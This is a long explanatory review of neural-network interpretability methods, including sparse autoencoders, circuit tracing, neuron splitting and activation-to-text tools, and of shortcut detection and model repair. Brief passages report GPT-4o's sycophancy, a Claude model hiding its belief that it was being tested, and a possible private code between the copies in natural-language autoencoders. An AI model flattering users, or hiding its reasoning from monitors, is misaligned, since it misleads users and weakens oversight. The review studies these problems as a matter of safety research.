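Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. That estimate was for one autoencoder in one layer, and studying how features interact requires several. Neel Nanda replied that converting lost performance into compute is difficult because the right scaling curve for a model is hard to find. Compute is still a better measure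 than the share of loss recovered, and Leo Gao agreed with Bushnaq on this point.

The GPT-4 figure is more than two years old, and newer designs rebuild activations more accurately at the same sparsity, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Working with neurons directly may reduce the model's performance less. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest neurons for each token, loss rose by 2.9 per cent. On the curve that Guide Labs fitted to small ordinary models, that rise would correspond to roughly 60 per cent of the original compute. The conversion is very rough because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a different and much larger model, but it helps explain why Cammarata would rather study neurons than train autoencoders.

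Users still get the original GPT-4, but the cause of a subtle mistake may lie in what the reconstruction left out.

### Autoencoders against simple baselines

An inaccurate reconstruction could still be useful. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods at detecting whether a passage contains a given concept and at steering a model to write about it. It used two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing autoencoder features. For each concept, the training data included 72 examples that contained it, written by another language model, and 72 that did not, which were ordinary answers from the Gemma model being tested.

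One of the simpler methods, difference-in-means, needs only subtraction:

direction = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

The dot product of this direction with a model's activations is the detection score, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activations steers the model.

The detection measure is the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some test passages were deliberately misleading. For a concept about bridges, such a passage might be about the card game bridge. The steering measure runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the answer includes the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluently it reads.

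| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Retraining with a few added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

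Choosing the feature with the training examples instead of by its label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the problem was poor labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the automatic labels often described particular words and missed more abstract ideas. But the better choice did nothing for steering. Even for detection, it only drew level with counting words, a method that never looks inside the model. (Counting words probably does unusually well here because passages written by language models have regularities in wording that the counts can pick up.)

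In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to autoencoders. When they selected and labelled the features with their own supervised method, steering came close to the LoRA result. This was a large improvement, though LoRA was itself well behind prompting in AxBench. The supervised method also gives up part of the original appeal of autoencoders, which was that they find concepts without labelled examples.

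Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes trained on labelled examples. The team reported in 2025 that probes took little compute and worked very well, and it gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

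*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) looked for conditions that might favour autoencoders, but probes based on them did not consistently beat ordinary ones, even in difficult conditions. Simpler methods did about as well as autoencoders at finding mislabelled data and accidental correlations, tasks where autoencoders had at first seemed good. The researchers also warn that a lower reconstruction error may not make an autoencoder more useful, so a better compute figure would not be enough to show that it is.

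A probe is well suited to detecting a known concept, because someone has already decided what to look for. An autoencoder should have the advantage when nobody knows what the network is doing. The benchmarks provide less evidence about that case, which is the one circuit tracing deals with.

### Tracing an acronym

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to follow a language model's computation on one prompt. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. Unlike an autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, so its features can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one.

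Replacing all the feed-forward layers with these features gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80 per cent confident, so the match on ordinary text would probably be higher. Even so, the match is too low for the replacement to be used in place of the original.

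The researchers therefore add an error term at every layer and position to make up the difference on the prompt they are studying. They also hold fixed the pattern of which tokens attend to which. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output, much as the residual in Steerling-8B guarantees that the rebuilt state is exact. With these parts fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions:

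contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features for their initials, which in turn lead to a feature for saying "DAG". With invented numbers, its input might be:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
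|---|---|---|---|
| Say D, from "Digital" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Say A, from "Analytics" | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Say G, from "Group" | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Inside an acronym | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Error terms | – | – | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 10.0 |

The graph predicts that suppressing the D feature would cut the input to 7.0. Ameisen and colleagues test such predictions by making the change in the original model. The effects were generally in the direction the graphs predicted, with some exceptions. These tests are needed because the error terms would force the graph's output to match the model's even if the features were meaningless.

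An error term also has no inputs in the graph, so the graph can't show what caused it. Fixing the attention pattern leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. The word "National" had almost no influence in the acronym graph, and the researchers suspect it mainly affected attention.

The size of these graphs is also a problem, since even a short prompt can produce one with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine in ten features and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour, but still leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections to examine.

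Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is only a rough success rate because they judged their own explanations. Explaining some prompts is better than explaining none, but someone investigating a particular failure can't switch to a prompt that is easier to explain.

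### Splitting a neuron without any error

Autoencoders and transcoders both leave an error because they learn an approximation. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by dividing up a neuron's existing weights. Suppose a neuron responds to both dogs and violins. The method collects the image regions that activate the neuron most and works out how much each neuron in the layer below contributed. It then groups regions with similar contributions and gives each group its own subunit.

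If an input matters clearly more to one group, that group's subunit gets the whole weight. If no group stands out, the subunits share the weight equally. Here is an invented neuron with three inputs:

| Input | Original weight | Dog subunit | Violin subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Strings | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Brightness | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A dog photograph with values of 1, 0 and 0.4 gives the original neuron a value of 2.4. The dog subunit gets 2.2 and the violin subunit 0.2, which add up to 2.4. The subunits' values always add up to the original neuron's value because the subunit weights in each row add up to the original weight.

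Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of the vision network DINOv2 and compared it with autoencoders and other ways of breaking up activations. Coherence measures the similarity among the images that activate a unit most. The prediction score measures how well a one-concept description predicts a unit's activation across the whole image set.

| Units | ImageNet accuracy | Coherence | Prediction score |
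|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 84.3% | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 77.6% | 19.3 | 10.8 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 84.3% | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 81.3% | 51.6 | 33.0 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 82.9% | 56.9 | 31.8 |
| DUNE | 84.3% | 64.9 | 34.1 |

Among the autoencoders, those with coherent features lost between one and three points of accuracy, and the one that kept its accuracy had less coherent features than the original neurons. DUNE did well on both coherence and accuracy. A panel of three language models that can view images ranked it second for coherence, behind an older method that lost six points of accuracy.

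The evidence that the subunits are meaningful has to come from the coherence and prediction scores. Unchanged accuracy is not evidence of this, since any division of the weights, even a random one, would preserve it. A steering test gives some further support. Bağcı and colleagues found the subunits that made an image-captioning model more likely to mention a cake, then suppressed them. The caption no longer mentioned the cake, and at several levels of removal this method kept more of the other objects in the caption than steering with autoencoders did.

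DUNE's exactness makes its explanations harder to read. Subunits are not sparse, so the violin subunit in the example is slightly active for a dog, and real subunits can also have negative activations that cancel one another. An autoencoder removes this clutter by discarding information, whereas DUNE leaves it in. Several neurons may also produce subunits for the same concept, and merging them would bring back an error. The method doesn't yet cover attention heads, and it explains each neuron only in terms of the layer below, whose neurons may be just as mixed.

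### Turning activations into text

The two best-known industrial interpretability teams have both moved away from seeking complete explanations. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would work directly on safety problems. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing something more complex only when those fail. This recommendation follows from their results with probes.

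Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey gives one reason: newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a problem that simple methods can't fully address. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who read only its output and written reasoning may miss more. Researchers still work on sparse autoencoders, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version that works with averages over a whole turn of conversation. But the team has found it more practical to translate activations into words.

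Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model they want to explain. One copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction:

activations → description → rebuilt activations

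This method has the same objective as the autoencoder but uses a passage of English instead of a sparse list of features. The passage can express things that no single feature label could. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods. Automated investigators using the tool also did better than baselines at examining a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

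The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In principle, the two copies could come to use a phrase as a private code that helps rebuild the activations but means something else to a person. Concept scores leak information in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that any particular description is right.

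The Jacobian lens, which takes less compute, reads out concepts from a model's middle layers by estimating how activations there affect later ones. It averages these estimates over many positions in the text, some of which add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, estimating the effect separately for each group and largely ignoring the groups that gave poor results.

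Anthropic now monitors its models in production using tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

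## Whether more accurate networks are harder for people to understand

Even if designing a network to be readable lowers its accuracy, more accurate networks are not necessarily harder to understand when none of them was designed to be readable. Most of the evidence is about image classifiers, because volunteers can judge photographs without training. The results conflict, largely because researchers have measured different things.

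### Guessing which photograph activates a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The smallest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), had 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. The researchers picked 767 units at random, roughly 85 from each network.

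For each unit, a volunteer saw nine photographs that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The volunteer then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more, so random guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

People were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, although the networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Readability also varied little with size among Cammarata's versions of InceptionV1, which covered a 300-fold range. When synthetic feature visualisations replaced the example photographs, people did worse, and their scores seemed to fall as the networks' accuracy rose.

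The 80 per cent figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs were the most and least activating ones available. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply, and were close to chance with synthetic images. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly, but little about how it responds to most images.

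### A program in place of the volunteers

Nine networks are too few to establish a trend, and the experiment had cost at least $12,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the volunteers with a program that measures how similar two images look. For each new photograph, it computes

lean = (average similarity to the strongly activating examples) − (average similarity to the weakly activating examples)

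and then

P(right choice) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (lean of right photograph − lean of wrong photograph)))

where α is a constant tuned on a few human scores. Suppose the right photograph has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets of examples, and the wrong one has 0.35 and 0.45. The leans are 0.3 and −0.1, and with an invented α of 5 the probability is 88 per cent. A unit's score is the average over 20 such choices.

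The program's scores correlated closely with the human scores, at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across units. In a harder test, the researchers used the program to pick the untested units in two networks that it rated easiest and hardest, and 236 new volunteers found them easy and hard as predicted.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower. The correlation was about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in scores. The networks also differ in age, layout and training data, any of which could explain the correlation.

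Following a single network through training avoids that problem. In a ResNet-50, the average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then fell as accuracy kept rising. The researchers offer the plausible hypothesis that the network starts with simple detectors for things like colours and later replaces them with more complex ones.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, applied the score to DINOv2, three older vision networks and three small language models. Units with higher scores were more likely to have a close counterpart in another network, though the pattern was weaker in the language models. This is some evidence that the score reflects more than the quirks of one network. Zhou and Klindt did not compare the scores with the networks' accuracy.

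### Right answers by elimination

A volunteer can choose the right photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. For instance, if the weakly activating examples all show corn, the new photograph without corn is probably the right choice. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by replacing the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit.

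People should have scored 50 per cent at baseline, but they scored 60.0 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. In the original study, the scores were 83 per cent for the ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the transformer, so the ResNet-50 had seemed easier to understand. The ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer's is about 26 points above its own, which reverses the order.

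The automated score has the same weakness, since it also uses the weakly activating examples. Suppose the strong examples don't help, because both new photographs have a similarity of 0.4 to them. If the right photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to the weak examples and the wrong one 0.5, the leans are 0.1 and −0.1, and the program still chooses correctly with a probability of 73 per cent. The ranking of 835 networks does not correct for this. If elimination works better for some kinds of network than others, part of the correlation with accuracy could be spurious.

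### Neurons and dictionary features

Single units may also be the wrong things to test. Under superposition, people could find every neuron confusing even if the features are clear. Researchers look for those features with dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared 80 neurons with 80 dictionary features in each of two networks. To match a feature to each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated the neuron most, broke down its layer's activations into ten recurring patterns and kept the pattern that was most often the strongest. Volunteers did the same two-choice task as before. The researchers tried to make it harder to answer by elimination by taking the weakly activating examples from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones, but they say this worked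 only partly.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Right choices, neurons | Right choices, dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | 72% | 77.1% | 81.5% |

With neurons, the networks did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand, but with dictionary features, the more accurate network was easier. The choice of units can therefore change which network looks more readable, though two networks can't establish a trend. Colin and colleagues suspect that ResNet-50 has more superposition, but in the 2026 journal version they describe its features only as more distributed and "potentially more superposed".

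The advantage of dictionary features may be somewhat overstated, because keeping the most common of ten patterns probably favours coherent ones, and the neurons were not selected this way. However, Dey (2025) also found combinations of neurons significantly more interpretable than single neurons, using a different method on AlexNet (*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*). Zimmermann and colleagues, by contrast, found no systematic difference when they used the automated score to compare a layer's own units with the features of two sparse autoencoders.

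### A score that rises with accuracy

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability*, report that more accurate networks are more interpretable. Their Inherent Interpretability Score measures how much of a network's accuracy survives when a classifier has to work from concepts. Each concept is a list of numbers, and its dot product with the network's final activations gives a concept score. The program sets the weakest scores to zero, trains a weighted sum on the rest and computes

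retention = (accuracy from the remaining concepts) / (accuracy from the original activations)

The Inherent Interpretability Score averages retention as the share of concepts removed rises from none to nearly all. If a network is 80 per cent accurate and the concept classifier is 76, 72 and 60 per cent accurate at three levels of removal, dividing each of those figures by 80 gives retentions of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75, with a plain average of 0.87.

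On the 200 bird species, accuracy rose from 63.4 per cent for ResNet-18 to 68.0 per cent for ResNet-152, and the score rose from 0.695 to 0.780. The pattern also held on ImageNet with four ways of defining the concepts, although it was less regular between networks of different design. Late in the training of a ResNet-50, this score rose with accuracy, while the automated unit score fell.

Both results can be right. Suppose one neuron responds only to cats and another only to violins, so a cat gives the activations (1, 0) and a violin gives (0, 1). Rotating these activations by 45 degrees turns the cat into (0.71, 0.71) and the violin into (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now responds equally to both, so a volunteer would find it hard to interpret. But the concept lists rotate too, which leaves every dot product, and therefore the retention, unchanged. A network can thus separate its classes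 more cleanly during training while its individual neurons become harder to recognise.

The Inherent Interpretability Score measures how well a short list of concept scores can stand in for the network. It may not measure interpretability, since no person takes part in the test. As with Jiang and colleagues' classifier built on random words, high accuracy doesn't show that the concepts' names fit. Removing most of the concepts makes the test stricter but doesn't check the names. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the most important concept for recognising a dowitcher, a wading bird, is "a sandpiper". From that name, a user can learn roughly what kind of bird the network detected but nothing about what it looked like.

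Shen and colleagues also claim that training a network for a higher score makes it more accurate. A simplified version of this training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.7 to 77.4 per cent. In their shorter runs of 100 passes through the data, accuracy was 77.1 per cent when the program removed a tenth of the concepts and 76.6 per cent when it removed none. This suggests that about two thirds of the improvement in those runs came without any pressure to use fewer concepts.

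### Pointing at features in six transformers

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two others that people can't solve by elimination. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and chose features that mattered to each network's classification of the same 559 photographs. Volunteers saw nine photographs that activated a feature strongly, heat maps of where it was active, and a synthetic image. Some then clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

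A click at a point of average activation scores 50, whether the feature covers a small spot or half the picture. If 70 per cent of the pixels are below the average, a click on a pixel at the 91st percentile scores

50 + 50 × (91 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 85

Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Network | Trained on | Pointing | Agreement | Confidence |
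|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of data for many uses. They have the highest ImageNet accuracy, but people understood their features less well than those of ViT-B, the network of the same size trained on labels. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, so impressions of how understandable a network is can be misleading.

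Six networks are too few to support the researchers' conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance. A correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate one. The six correlations between interpretability and performance on classification and segmentation (marking out the objects in an image) were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. The correlations for a third task, judging which regions belong to the same object, were close to zero. The results are compatible with either a moderate tradeoff or none.

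The results count against a strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP are about equally accurate on ImageNet, yet CLIP's pointing score is more than eight points higher than the other two. The best predictor of people's understanding was how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the image, which had a correlation of 0.91 with pointing scores. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2. Developers may therefore be able to train for more understandable features, but this study did not vary that part of the training alone to measure how it affects accuracy.

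### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Recognising a feature is useful only if it helps someone do something, such as deciding whether to trust a prediction. *HIVE* (2021) describes tests of this in which nearly 1,000 people saw explanations from BagNet, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and Grad-CAM, a post hoc heat-map method. The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and didn't differ enough between right and wrong predictions for people to tell which predictions were right.

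An explanation can mislead people even when it is accurate about why the network chose its answer. If ProtoPNet mistakes a Brewer's sparrow for a clay-coloured sparrow because their heads look alike, it may show the user a clay-coloured sparrow's head that does resemble the one in the photograph, which makes the wrong answer convincing.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities that people judge very differently. HIVE also hid the prototypes' activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these networks use them. The objection is fair for comparisons between prototype designs. But showing the values might not have helped people catch mistakes, because a network picks the class with the highest total, so the values support its answer whether or not it is right.

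Barez and colleagues define two measures that separate understanding a model from being able to repair it:

explanation utility = P(person predicts the model correctly, with the explanation) − P(same, without it)

debugging utility = P(person fixes the error, with the explanation) − P(same, without it)

The ResNet-50's score, 23 points above its baseline, comes close to measuring explanation utility, but only for single units and extreme photographs. None of these experiments measured debugging utility, because no participant had to fix anything. In HIVE, participants often couldn't tell that there was an error.

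## Finding and correcting a mistake that keeps coming back

A network that has learned something wrong will repeat the mistake whenever the same conditions arise. To correct it, someone has to notice that the errors follow a pattern, find the cause, change the model, and check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

All four are easy with an n-gram model, because a text search finds the passages behind a bad prediction, and deleting them changes only the predictions that use their counts. In a neural network, each weight contributes to many different answers, so nobody can look up the cause of a mistake, and a correction may change unrelated answers. Testers can check only a sample of those answers.

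Readable parts help with some of these steps. Users of a concept bottleneck can correct a wrong concept score, and Gao and colleagues predicted a bracket-counting failure by reading a circuit. But readable parts don't guarantee a repair. Editing Steerling-8B's concepts lost more correct answers than it gained. Researchers can also repair a network they don't understand. For example, they reduced the text that Whisper invents without isolating the mechanism that produces it.

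### Shortcuts that raise the test score

A mistake is hard to notice if the test data has the same flaw as the training data. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses very accurately. To see why, they divided its score among the pixels, working backwards one step at a time. For example, if a unit's share was 8 and its two inputs had contributed 3 and 1 to its value, the inputs received 6 and 2.

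For some horse photographs, most of the classifier's "horse" score came from the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the "horse" score, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and entrants of the PASCAL challenge had overlooked the tags for many years.

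This classifier used Fisher vectors, the hand-designed features that deep networks replaced, and was not itself a neural network. A deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. But neural networks also learn shortcuts. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same horse shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues' deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that a program had added to make the pictures square. The researchers missed the padding when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only when a program grouped similar maps.

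In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a shortcut with more serious consequences. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The records listed pneumonia for 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives an X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

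A program could do well on the combined data without looking for pneumonia at all. Suppose it gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low one, with ties counting as half. About 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20 per cent of those without, so the AUC is

½ + ½ × (0.91 − 0.20) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues tried this on their test set and got 0.861. A neural network could easily learn to do the same, because one that they trained to recognise the source of an X-ray was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from both places.

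| Test X-rays | AUC of the network trained on both sources |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did about as well in Indiana as within either of its own sources, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 does not mean it had stopped working there. The combined figure of 0.931 was too high because the network could tell the two sources apart.

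Another experiment showed that the shortcut could also make diagnosis worse. The researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When 5 per cent of the X-rays from each source showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the combined AUC rose to 0.899 and Indiana's fell to 0.641. The pattern is clear, although Indiana's figures are imprecise because it had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia.

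The cause of the mistake was harder to find than the mistake itself. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image, but covering it would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same weakness in networks for detecting COVID-19, which were accurate on X-rays from sources used in training but performed poorly on others.

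### Looking for a fault that nobody suspects

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag with a post hoc explanation, which suggests that engineers could check for shortcuts with heat maps. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this by planting a shortcut. They put all the birds in their training photographs against the sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. The network trained on these photographs was 97 per cent accurate at telling sky from bamboo in pictures with no animals.

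The heat maps did highlight the backgrounds. The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a model for sale. With heat maps from three methods, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a model with a planted background shortcut and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most people noticed that the maps highlighted the background, yet some still recommended the model with the shortcut. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because its answers were wrong, and a shortcut model gives few wrong answers until the background changes.

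*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when users don't know what to look for. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. They classed a model as a shortcut model if adding the same feature to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time. They also had 200 people rate models for dog breeds, and warned only some of the participants about possible shortcuts.

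| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The ratings are medians, and 5 means "definitely" recommend. When people were not warned, none of the explanations led them to reject the shortcut model, although heat maps and concepts made them less willing to recommend it. When they were warned, only the concept method led them to clearly reject it. Someone has to define the suspicious concept before using that method, so it can confirm a suspected shortcut but is unlikely to reveal one that nobody suspected.

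Heat maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the hospital tag to some extent even when the network did not use it. For ordinary images without a tag, most methods gave maps for the shortcut network that were only weakly similar to those for the sound network. A careful comparison might therefore expose the shortcut, but an engineer who already had a sound network would not need to diagnose the other one.

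*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. This is supported by the fact that Lapuschkin and colleagues found the aeroplane padding without looking for it. But they needed a program to sort the maps for a whole data set, while the people in both of Adebayo and colleagues' studies had to judge a model from a few examples.

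### Removing a label or a whole update

A company can stop a mistake from appearing even when its cause is unknown. In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, reported that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and blocked the word. In a report from January 2018 reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a Google spokesperson confirmed that "gorilla" was still missing from searches and image tags, and that the company also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

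The block lasted at least eight years. In May 2023, PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reported that the app still could not find photographs of gorillas. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) attributed the continued block to a fear of repeating the mistake, although image recognition had improved greatly by then.

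That fear is reasonable, because the fourth step is the hardest. Even if Google had retrained the network with more varied photographs and tested it on millions of faces without finding an error, it could not have inspected the network to confirm that the offensive mistake would never happen again. Removing the label does guarantee that, but the feature no longer works for photographs of gorillas, and whatever made the network confuse the images may remain.

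OpenAI also removed a fault before it understood the cause. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and the new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results of the standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and released the update.

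OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it published a tentative explanation of the cause. The update had combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

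Restoring an old version is quick and fairly safe, because people already know how that version behaves. But it discards every improvement in the update, and it works only if an earlier version without the fault exists.

### Rewriting one stored fact

A more precise repair would change one wrong fact and leave everything else alone. Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed a method for this, called ROME (rank-one model editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

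The researchers first tried to locate facts in a language model. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model continues with "Seattle". They added random noise to its representation of "Space Needle", so it no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations, one layer and one token at a time, to see which brought the answer back. Restoring the activations of feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject's name, had a strong effect.

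ROME therefore treats a table of weights W in one of these layers as a kind of lookup table. The layer's neurons produce a list of numbers k, the key, for the subject, and the layer outputs Wk. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the program takes the Eiffel Tower's key k\* and searches for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Rome". It then replaces the weights with

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ / (uᵀk\*)

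where u is the key adjusted for how common its parts are in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the layer now produces the new output for the Eiffel Tower.

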